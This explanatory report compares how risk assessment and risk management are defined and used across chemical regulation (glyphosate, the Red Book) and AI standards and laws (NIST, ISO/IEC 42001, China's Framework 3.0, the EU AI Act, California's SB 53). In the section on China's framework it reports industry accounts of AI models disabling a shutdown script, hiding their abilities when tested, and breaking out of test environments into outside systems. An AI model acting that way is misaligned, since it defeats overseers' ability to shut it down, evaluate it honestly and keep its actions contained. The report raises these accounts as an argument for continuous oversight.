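| International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization | Can it cause cancer? | "Probably carcinogenic to humans" (2015) |
| EFSA | What risks does its use as a pesticide pose? | Unlikely to pose a cancer hazard (2015); no "critical areas of concern", but some data gaps (2023) |
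| European Commission, with the member states | Should the EU allow it, for how long and on what conditions? | Approved for five years (2017), then for ten (2023) |

IARC classifies agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, whatever the size of the risk. It puts processed meat in the same top category as tobacco smoke, although smoking kills far more people. Its work corresponds to the first of the Red Book's four steps. A regulator could therefore accept IARC's finding on a chemical and still approve the chemical if exposure was low enough.

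In 2015, EFSA set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight, or 30 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. It estimated that people's diets contained far less.

But the different questions only partly explain the conflict, because EFSA also answered IARC's question and disagreed. IARC used only publicly available studies and considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, while EFSA also used companies' unpublished studies and concentrated on glyphosate itself. They also interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently. In mice, certain tumours tended to become more common at higher doses. IARC's experts gave weight to this trend, but EFSA's reviewers discounted it, partly because similar numbers of tumours had appeared in untreated mice in other experiments.

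Under EU pesticide law, glyphosate's approval could have depended on this disagreement about hazard. The Commission generally can't approve a substance that the EU has classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen unless human exposure is negligible. IARC's classification doesn't trigger this restriction, and the EU's chemicals agency decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

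That left the decision to the Commission and the member states. They also had to choose how long any renewal would last, which toxicologists could not calculate. In 2016 the Commission proposed renewing the approval for 15 years, but it could not get enough votes, and the governments eventually agreed to five. In 2023 the governments failed to reach the required majority for or against another renewal, so the Commission had to decide and chose ten years. It also banned the use of glyphosate to dry out crops just before harvest.

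Separating the institutions made it easy to see who had decided what, but some people still distrusted the assessment. More than a million people signed a petition to ban glyphosate that also objected to regulators' reliance on studies the public could not see. In response, the EU changed the General Food Law in 2019 to require EFSA to publish most of the studies companies submit. That is closer to the Red Book's remedy of letting outsiders check the work.

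### Value judgements inside the assessment

The National Research Council committee did not think scientists could finish an assessment without making policy choices, and these choices make assessment harder to separate from management. It listed 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where the evidence may be insufficient and the assessor has to choose among scientifically plausible assumptions. For example, only some benign tumours become malignant, so an assessor has to decide whether to count benign tumours as evidence that a chemical causes cancer.

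These choices can greatly affect the result. The committee cited an earlier study that used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine, a type of carcinogen, that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. The estimates ranged from 0.03 to 2.7 parts per billion. A limit meant to hold the risk to the rats at one in a million would therefore be 90 times stricter with one model than with another. Converting doses from animals to humans could change an estimate by a factor of up to 35.

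When the science does not favour any option, an assessor may choose the most cautious one to protect the public. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the economic and social policy involved in risk management. It was particularly worried that assessors might make cautious assumptions about chemicals their agency wanted to restrict and relaxed ones about the rest. A guideline that fixes the same assumption for every chemical makes this harder, though the committee wanted to allow exceptions where good scientific evidence supported them.

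The Codex Alimentarius Commission requires risk managers to set the risk assessment policy before the assessment begins, after consulting the assessors and other interested parties. This leaves the value judgements to people who can be held accountable for them, and it commits the managers to a policy before they know what the assessment will find.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that values affect scientific judgments that no guideline can settle. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) examines experiments on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in which pathologists counted tumours on slides of liver tissue from exposed rats. Other pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 and 1990 and got different counts, because some of the slides were borderline. Calling a borderline growth malignant may contribute to a needless restriction, while calling it benign may leave people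 exposed to a carcinogen. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas thinks scientists should consider the consequences of such errors when deciding how much evidence is enough.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had given the classic reply to an earlier version of this argument in 1956. He held that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let others decide whether to act. His approach works fairly well for the final estimate, and both the Red Book committee and Codex ask assessors to describe their uncertainty. It works less well for the slides, because a pathologist who reported a probability for every growth would still have to decide which slides were clear enough to use and which features to look for.

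On Douglas's view, assessors may let values influence how they judge borderline cases, but may not ignore clear evidence just because its consequences are unwelcome. A pathologist, for example, may count borderline growths as malignant because missing a carcinogen would be worse than raising a false alarm. Her argument refutes the claim that assessment is free of values, but there is still a good reason to keep assessment distinct from management. Officials can set the general level of caution in public, and assessors can record their remaining judgements so that others can check them.

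### Starting from the decision

A quarter of a century after the Red Book, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was following the book's four steps, but some major assessments had taken more than ten years. The agency had been assessing the solvent trichloroethylene since the 1980s and still had not finished. A new National Research Council committee investigated the delays in *Science and Decisions* (2009).

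The committee kept the four steps and the conceptual distinction between assessment and management, but changed the starting point. The agency had traditionally responded to evidence of a possible danger by asking how probable and how serious the harm was. The committee wanted it to ask first what could be done about the danger, and then design an assessment that would help officials choose among the options.

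In the committee's three-phase scheme, officials, assessors and other interested people first define the problem and list the options. The assessors then plan and carry out the assessment, estimating the risk under existing conditions and under each option. They check whether the assessment has enough information to tell the options apart, and return to planning if it doesn't. Finally, the officials weigh the results with costs and other factors and decide.

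Suppose officials can remove nearly all of the solvent from the city's water either by installing filters or by switching to another reservoir. Five more years of research into the solvent's exact potency would not help them choose. They would do better to find out whether the new reservoir has contaminants of its own.

Under this approach, officials who help to design an assessment may steer it towards the option they prefer, or leave an option off the list. The Red Book committee would have recognised this danger, and *Science and Decisions* raises the same concern. It insists that officials must not inappropriately influence the assessment, calls for outsiders to be involved at every stage, and proposes trial projects to test whether the safeguards work. It also notes that officials would usually consider doing nothing as one of the options.

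The committee also found value judgements that nobody had consciously made. The EPA's assessors often left out chemicals that researchers had barely studied, which had the same effect on the decision as assuming they were harmless. The committee recommended replacing such unwritten assumptions with explicit ones and setting clear standards for when assessors could depart from them.

### Who judges what is acceptable

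ISO treats comparing a risk with a limit as part of assessment, whereas the Red Book tradition leaves the decision-maker to judge whether the risk is acceptable. In the chatbot example, analysts who followed the Red Book would have reported six serious harms a month (range three to 12) without comparing that figure with a limit. The managers would then have decided whether six was too many, perhaps after finding out what the nurses would cost.

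Analysts don't choose the limit in either tradition. The traditions differ mainly in when the limit is set. An organisation that sets it before the assessment can less easily justify accepting whatever level of risk the assessment finds. Officials who decide afterwards can weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, as several US laws require. Setting the limit first is safer for a company that profits from the activity it is assessing, while deciding afterwards makes more sense for a regulator that has to balance many people's interests, provided it explains its reasons in public.

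Regulators sometimes set a numerical risk threshold in advance. In the 1970s the FDA proposed treating a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk from drug residues in meat as insignificant. Analysts can then compare the estimated risk with the threshold themselves, as they do under ISO's scheme.

Toxicologists often build a judgement about acceptability into the assessment. EFSA's acceptable daily intake for glyphosate is one example. The EPA's equivalent for effects other than cancer is the "reference dose", an amount that it considers unlikely to cause appreciable harm. *Science and Decisions* objected that the reference dose separates safety from possible harm without showing how the risk changes above and below it. The report proposed redefining the dose in terms of an explicit level of acceptable risk, the percentage of people whose risk would be above or below that level, and how confident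 the assessors were. Officials could then see how many more people a stricter limit would protect, and decide whether the extra protection was worth the cost.

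## How do AI risk standards use the two terms?

Nearly all the main voluntary standards for AI risk cover more than assessment, but they use the same terms for different activities. To see what a standard requires, a reader has to check it for the six functions described in the first section, from setting criteria to monitoring. Most of the standards provide a process and let the organisation using them set the limit on acceptable risk.

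### Assessing risks and assessing safeguards

Much of the vocabulary began in computer security, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (SP 800-39, 2011) divides risk management into framing, assessing, responding to and monitoring risk. Framing means deciding how to approach risk in general before looking at particular risks. In an introductory guide, NIST (2024) says framing should produce a strategy covering the organisation's risk tolerance, its assumptions and constraints, and its plans for the other three parts. Framing is close to setting the scope and criteria in ISO 31000, and responding is roughly what ISO calls treatment, so these differences are only in wording.

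NIST leaves the details to other guides, including SP 800-30, whose subject has changed. The first version, *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002), covered both assessing and reducing risks. NIST withdrew it in September 2012 and reused the number for *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Ross, 2012), which covers only assessment and explains how to prepare an assessment, conduct it and keep it up to date. A company policy that cites "SP 800-30" without a date could therefore refer to either guide.

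Analysts who follow the 2012 guide work out who might attack a system, which weaknesses they could use, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. They then rank the risks by size. Evaluating the risks, which means deciding whether each is tolerable, is a separate step, because even the largest may be tolerable, or the tenth may be far too high. Under SP 800-39, officials consider the organisation's risk tolerance when they choose a response, so NIST's "assessment" ends earlier than ISO's.

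In SP 800-37, which US federal agencies use to approve their computer systems, "assess" means checking whether the safeguards are in place, work as intended and meet the requirements. Step 4 of an earlier edition was called "Assess Security Controls", according to PNNL, a US national laboratory. The 2018 edition shortens the name to "Assess", but the assessor's job is the same. After the assessment, a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Agencies estimate the risk itself mainly in an earlier step, "Prepare".

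Suppose a hospital's rules require staff to back up patient records every midnight. An assessor confirms that the backups run and that staff can restore them, so the safeguard passes. If criminals lock the hospital's computers at 6 p.m., it still loses 18 hours of prescriptions and test results. The assessor did the job correctly, but somebody else had to estimate how likely such an attack was and decide whether that loss was tolerable.

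An AI company can create the same confusion by announcing that it has "assessed" a chatbot. The company may have estimated the risk to users, or it may only have confirmed that a filter blocks the requests on a test list.

### NIST's framework for AI

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations that design, build or use AI. The framework defines risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, whether good or bad. It defines risk management, in wording taken from ISO, as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". Scholars writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University point out that this definition is broad.

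The framework lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should aim for, in four groups that NIST calls functions.

| NIST's function | Outcomes | Work it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Setting policies, assigning responsibility, training staff |
| Map | 18 | Describing the system's purpose and users, setting risk tolerance, identifying impacts and estimating their likelihood and size |
| Measure | 22 | Testing the system, analysing risks, tracking them over time |
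| Manage | 13 | Deciding whether to proceed, choosing and carrying out responses, monitoring after deployment |

NIST's Map and Measure functions contain most of risk assessment, but their boundaries differ from ISO's. Map includes setting criteria, which ISO places before assessment, and Measure includes some of the monitoring that ISO places after it. Manage, the smallest of the four functions, covers what an organisation does about the risks it has found. A company that has only a Manage programme therefore doesn't yet have risk management as ISO defines it.

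In the medical chatbot example, the company would set its limit of one serious harm a month under Map. It would make its estimate of six under Map and Measure, and hire the nurses under Manage. A rule about who may raise the limit would belong under Govern.

NIST asks organisations to determine and document their risk tolerance but doesn't prescribe a level. It goes further than ISO 31000 by saying that when an AI system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. This applies, for example, when severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. But the organisation itself judges whether its system presents unacceptable risk, and using NIST's framework is voluntary.

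NIST also lets organisations choose how to estimate likelihood and severity. Murphy and Matthews (2026) write in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that staff usually end up scoring each risk on a two-dimensional grid, mostly by intuition. Those staff often have a reason to keep the scores low, because a high rating may delay a launch or require spending on safeguards.

Murphy and Matthews propose replacing these guesses with 64 factors that someone can document or measure. To assess the risk of a biased decision, an assessor would ask whether anyone has tested for bias, how varied the affected population is, whether the application is new and how often similar incidents have happened, rather than estimate the likelihood directly. Outsiders could check those answers more easily than a guess. But a total of factor scores is not a probability, and someone still has to decide how much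 each factor counts and what total is too high.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Those edits would change which harms the framework mentions, but not how it divides work among its four functions.

### ISO/IEC's standards for AI

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies ISO 31000 to AI and keeps its process, including the three stages of assessment. Most of its additions help with risk identification. Its annexes list objectives that AI can affect, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and sources of risk, such as a high level of automation or a lack of transparency. They also match risk management work to the stages of a system's life. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations following the standard should consider groups ranging from customers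 and suppliers to affected communities and society at large.

ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so companies can follow as much of it as they like. It is based on the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, so its committee will probably have to revise it once ISO finishes the next edition.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is stricter. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work, and auditors can certify organisations against it. An organisation must first set criteria that distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. One clause requires a risk assessment that identifies, analyses and evaluates risks. Another requires risk treatment, in which the organisation chooses safeguards, compares them with a list of 38 and justifies leaving out any on the list. Designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept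 the residual risk. Later clauses require monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action.

ISO/IEC 42001 therefore includes all six functions, and its separate clauses make it hard to present an assessment as treatment. But it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so two companies with similar chatbots could both obtain certificates even if one tolerates one serious harm a month and the other tolerates 20. A certificate shows that auditors found a working management system, but the risk could still be high.

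The standards also work less well for general-purpose AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that under ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation is expected to determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer. A company that adapts another developer's model and sells the result may have all three roles. There is no standard way to list everything such a product depends on, or to decide who is responsible where the parts meet. Even if each company assesses its own part properly, they could all miss a risk that arises between the parts.

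### Impact assessment and risk assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 has a third clause, on "AI system impact assessment", and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to carry one out. An impact assessment covers how a system could affect individuals, groups and societies. A risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 covers what could help the organisation achieve its own objectives for AI or prevent it from doing so.

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. The tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants under 50 and 6% of those aged 50 or over. If 2,000 of the qualified applicants are in the older group, the tool wrongly rejects 120 of them, compared with 60 at the younger group's rate. The employer still fills every job with a good candidate. If its only objective is to fill vacancies quickly and well, the employer may find little wrong when it assesses the risks, apart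 from the chance of a lawsuit.

An impact assessment would start with the applicants. It would include the 60 extra rejections even if the employer were certain that they would happen and that nobody would sue. An impact assessment also covers benefits, such as faster replies to everyone who applied.

The risk assessment and the impact assessment overlap. When an organisation assesses risk, ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to estimate consequences for individuals and societies and to consider the results of the impact assessment. An employer that had made fairness one of its objectives should therefore find the problem in both assessments. But considering a result doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, so the employer's criteria still matter. If they cover only legal and financial losses, the employer could record the 60 rejections in its impact assessment and still approve the tool.

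In these standards, impact "assessment" includes some work that ISO normally places outside assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as a process for identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts, and the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005 also covers approval, monitoring and review. A completed impact assessment may therefore contain decisions as well as findings.

Ziosi and colleagues think that impact assessment frameworks generally tell organisations to consider dimensions such as well-being, fairness, privacy and safety, but give too little help with choosing among them. The employer in the example knows who applied, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know who will use it or for what, which makes the choice even harder.

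### China's framework

China's equivalent has "governance" in its title instead of "risk management". Its publisher, TC260, is a national cybersecurity standards committee that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's most influential AI standards body. The first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), was explicitly based on risk management. The third came out on 14 September 2026. According to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), it keeps the same basic approach of classifying risks, responding with technical measures, and adding broader governance.

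TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks, such as a model making things up, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from how people use it. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. Separate chapters cover technical countermeasures, governance measures, and guidance for the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI.

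The framework also grades risks by factors that include where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, and then matches measures to the grade. Grading is a sensible way to decide how much scrutiny a system needs, but these three factors don't amount to an estimate of likelihood and severity. Two hospitals that use the same system on the same scale would get the same grade from them, even if doctors checked every result at only one hospital. To know its residual risk, an organisation would also have to analyse its safeguards.

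Officials describe assessment as continuing after launch. In the state media report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (CNR, 2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research says testers should keep adjusting their tests as the technology changes. Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the internet regulator, admits in the same report that routine professional testing is still lacking for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components, and safety guardrails.

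The new version gives much more attention to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The longest of its three appendices is an "Agentic AI risk management framework", separate from the appendix on grading. The main text divides agents' risks into four groups:

- misuse of identities and permissions, for example when an agent has more access than its task needs
- faulty reasoning and planning, including attackers diverting an agent to another goal
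- compromised tools and services that the agent calls on
- corrupted, badly kept or stolen memory

TC260 also cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that hid their abilities when they recognised a test. In some cases, models seeking better test scores broke out of the test environment and into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. This behaviour also strengthens the case for managing agents continuously rather than relying on a single assessment before launch, because an agent might behave differently after the test, and its permissions, tools and memory can change.

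Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects it to have practical effect. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen says regulators may use it as a benchmark when overseeing AI products.

### Different words and missing functions

The word "assessment" has no settled meaning in Chinese guidance either. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance from the Chinese government research institute CAICT, lists risk identification, assessment and response as separate steps, whereas ISO includes identification in assessment. This affects only the labels, because someone identifies the risks either way. The last column of the table shows more important differences.

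| Document | What "assessment" means | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-39 | Identifying, estimating and ranking risks | The level of tolerable risk |
| SP 800-30 (2012) | The same, in detail | Setting criteria and treating risks, which other NIST guides cover |
| SP 800-37 | In the step called "Assess", checking safeguards | The acceptable level, which a senior official judges |
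| NIST AI framework | Mostly the work in Map and Measure | The level of tolerable risk, and whether to use the framework |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Identification, analysis and evaluation | The criteria, and whether to follow the guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The same | The content of the criteria, which it requires organisations to set |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Examining effects on people and societies | The organisation's wider treatment of risk, which ISO/IEC 42001 covers |
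| Framework 3.0 | Grading risks, plus repeated testing and checks | Whether to adopt it, unless regulators insist |

Committees have a good reason not to set a single limit. The same standard may apply to a spam filter and a system that reads cancer scans, and no number would suit both. Limits for particular uses would be more practical, as they are in aviation and nuclear power, but until someone sets them, companies will choose their own. This is one reason European standards bodies are writing separate standards to support the EU's AI Act.

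### Can the right process still miss the harm?

The Knight scholars compare NIST's framework with the EU's AI Act, US rules for federal agencies, the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, and voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. They ask what each is meant to protect, who has to manage the risk, which tools to use, and which part of the system to change. They mainly object that these efforts increasingly focus on AI models, although harm usually also depends on the people and institutions around a model.

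The Knight scholars compare this with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. Attention to the failed levees led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. In AI, each company may reduce the dangers in its own component while nobody checks whether fewer people come to harm. They would start from a harm and work back through everything that contributes to it, much as Leveson starts from the accident a system must prevent.

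They also object to leaving developers and deployers in charge. Companies know their systems best, but they have little independence and don't represent everyone affected, and their routines can filter out unwelcome information about risk. Other researchers reply that regulators have too little expertise and money to do the work themselves. The Knight scholars accept that companies' knowledge is necessary, and want outside specialists to help choose the safeguards as well as take part in testing.

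The Knight scholars credit NIST's framework with considering organisations and uses as well as models, but say NIST's later work has narrowed to technical questions. For example, when the US and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 before release, they relied mainly on standard industry tests. The scholars prefer the US rules for federal agencies, which the Trump administration reissued in 2025, because they require agencies to assess a specific use of AI, such as deciding who receives a benefit.

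Starting from a specific use works well when people already know the harm. The Knight scholars' extended example is sexual images that abusers make of real people without their consent, where victims, police, websites and payment companies can help identify what to change. It works less well for a new ability that nobody has misused yet. A developer may have to start with the model, because there are no victims or incidents to work back from.

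## Do AI laws require assessment or management?

AI laws require both assessment and management, but often from different organisations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risk, and some organisations that use those systems to assess it. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" risks. California lets large developers design their own way of managing catastrophic risk, provided they publish and follow it. Colorado passed a law that listed assessment and management as separate duties, then replaced it before either duty took effect.

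### Article 9: a duty to manage

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI systems as high-risk if they are used for certain purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if they are safety components of regulated products such as lifts. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system and sells it under its own name the "provider", and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

Providers must run a risk management system. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of the provision, describes it as a "continuous iterative process" with four steps:

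1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt measures to address the risks.

In ISO's vocabulary, steps 1 to 3 are assessment and step 4 is treatment. Monitoring feeds into step 3. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This is close to the order of priority in Guide 51. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, as in the medical device standard.

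The hiring tool from the previous section wrongly rejects qualified older applicants twice as often as younger ones. Its provider would have to identify the age gap, estimate how many people it affects, and try to remove it by changing the model before relying on a warning to employers. The provider would test the tool before release against measures and thresholds it had set beforehand. If employers' data later showed the gap widening, the provider would have to repeat these steps.

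Article 9 therefore covers nearly all of the six functions, but it sets no level of acceptable risk. It requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider does, and for most of the listed uses the provider also certifies its own compliance.

The provision also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This divides responsibility fairly, since a provider can't stop an employer from ignoring its instructions. But read literally, it excludes a serious risk that can't be reduced in these ways from the provider's duty, even though a provider should consider not selling a system that poses such a risk.

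The drafting is also inconsistent about misuse. Step 4 refers only to the risks from step 1, which come from intended use, but a later paragraph calls for reducing all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated. The broader reading makes more sense, because there would be little point in estimating the risks of misuse without reducing them.

### Postponed until 2027 and 2028

Article 9 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, postponed it. Systems for listed uses must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons included delays in writing standards and in setting up national authorities.

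A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 and never have to set up a risk management system for it, as long as it did not significantly change the design.

### The European standard behind Article 9

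Providers can comply with Article 9 without following a standard. But if a product meets a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it also meets the corresponding legal requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 is a poor fit for this role because it deals largely with an organisation's own objectives. The draft European standard, prEN 18228, states that it is not for managing risks to organisations themselves.

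Progress on the standard has been slow. The drafting committee finished a version in December and sent it to the European Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). National standards bodies received a draft for comment in May 2026, and the German body, DIN (2026), held its public consultation from 11 September to 11 November. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. If the committee meets that date, providers of hiring tools will have about eight months to adapt. A companion standard on quality management is further ahead. The Commission announced that standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

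The draft European standard's process resembles that of the medical device standard. A provider must set objective criteria, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Like Article 9, the standard will therefore leave the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Outsiders may have little influence on the first edition of the AI standards. To save time, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that these standards could skip the final vote if the consultation went well, in which case the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

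### Article 27: a duty to assess

Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, lists these deployers as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. A city council that bought the hiring tool would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain would not.

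The council would describe how, how often and for how long it plans to use the tool, who is likely to be affected, and which specific harms they might suffer. It would also describe its human oversight and what it would do if the harms occurred, including how people could complain. It would then send the results to the national authority and update them if circumstances changed.

Article 27 covers risk identification well but analysis only loosely, since nobody has to estimate a likelihood. It includes some planning for treatment, but it sets no risk criteria and doesn't require comparing risks with a limit. A council could therefore report the age gap accurately and still use the tool, although other rules, including discrimination law, might stop it. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a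 risk as the Act defines it. That is a management duty, but it applies once the system is in use.

Legal scholars disagree about how much these assessments can achieve. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, treats Article 27 as a minimum, so public authorities in member states may examine a system more rigorously before using it. States have less freedom over providers' duties, which the Act harmonises fully so that products can circulate across the EU. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies. A council that checked only those 23 could miss others.

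### Article 55: "assess and mitigate"

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The most capable ones may carry "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists four duties for providers of models with systemic risk: evaluate the model, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone them.

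Article 55 goes further than Article 27 because "mitigate" requires action. But it doesn't specify how far a provider must reduce a risk, who decides whether the provider has done enough, or whether the provider must hold back a model it can't make safe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, covers much of this gap. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. Providers may use the Code to demonstrate compliance until there is a European standard. Those that don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

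The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments.

| Commitment | What the provider undertakes | Place in ISO's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write, follow and update a plan for handling systemic risk | Scope, criteria and review |
| 2. Identification | Identify systemic risks and describe how each could lead to harm | Identification |
| 3. Analysis | Gather information, test the model, estimate probability and severity, and monitor after release | Analysis and monitoring |
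| 4. Acceptance | Set criteria, compare the risks with them, and decide whether to proceed | Criteria, evaluation and decision |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Make the model safer, for example by filtering its training data or its answers | Treatment |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model from theft and unauthorised access | Treatment |
| 7. Model reports | Explain to the Commission's AI Office why the risks are acceptable | Recording and reporting |
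| 8. Responsibilities | Decide who in the company answers for risk, and give them resources | Accountability |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track incidents and report them to the authorities | Monitoring and reporting |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records, and publish summaries where necessary | Recording and communication |

Only Commitments 2 and 3 and part of Commitment 4 are risk assessment in ISO's sense. The rest is the work around assessment, so the phrase "assessment and mitigation" covers most of what ISO calls risk management.

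Commitment 2 names four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for others. Under Commitment 3, they estimate each risk in numbers or words. This commitment also includes monitoring after release, because the information improves later estimates. ISO treats monitoring as a separate activity.

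Commitment 4 goes furthest in turning assessment into management. The provider must define measurable levels of risk, based at least on what a model can do, and explain which levels are acceptable and why. It must leave a safety margin, partly because its tests may have missed something. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model, or by adding safeguards and reassessing the risks. ISO 31000, by contrast, would let an organisation record an unacceptable risk and carry on.

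Under Commitment 8, the company must assign four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the work, the head of research might own the risks of a new model, a chief risk officer might support and monitor that work, and internal auditors might check it. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Assigning responsibility matters because a safety team may know that a risk is too high but have no authority to delay a launch.

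The provider still chooses its own criteria, and the Code gives outsiders less influence over them than ISO recommends. But the provider must justify its choice to the AI Office, which can challenge it.

### California: publish a plan and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

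A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches:

- using national and international standards and good industry practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model reaches them
- applying mitigations based on those assessments
- reviewing both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
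- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased models from theft
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that its staff carry out the framework
- assessing and managing risks from its own internal use of models, including a model evading human oversight

The developer must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its assessments and says how far third parties were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

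All six functions appear on the list, so SB 53 covers management as well as assessment. But the developer chooses the thresholds, the mitigations and the conditions for release. The law requires it to follow its own framework, and specific commitments are much easier to enforce than vague ones. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen unless its safeguards stop 99% of test attacks. If it releases the model with safeguards that stop 90%, it has broken the law. If another developer promises only that senior staff will "carefully consider" the test results, a breach would be hard to prove. Companies that wrote their safety frameworks partly to satisfy SB 53 therefore had a reason to keep them vague.

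In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say California's main choices include how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how to triage incident reports. They defend the law's flexibility by arguing that policymakers have to choose between acting too early, which could entrench rules that don't work, and acting too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies a way to check what companies say. The resulting evidence can then inform stricter laws.

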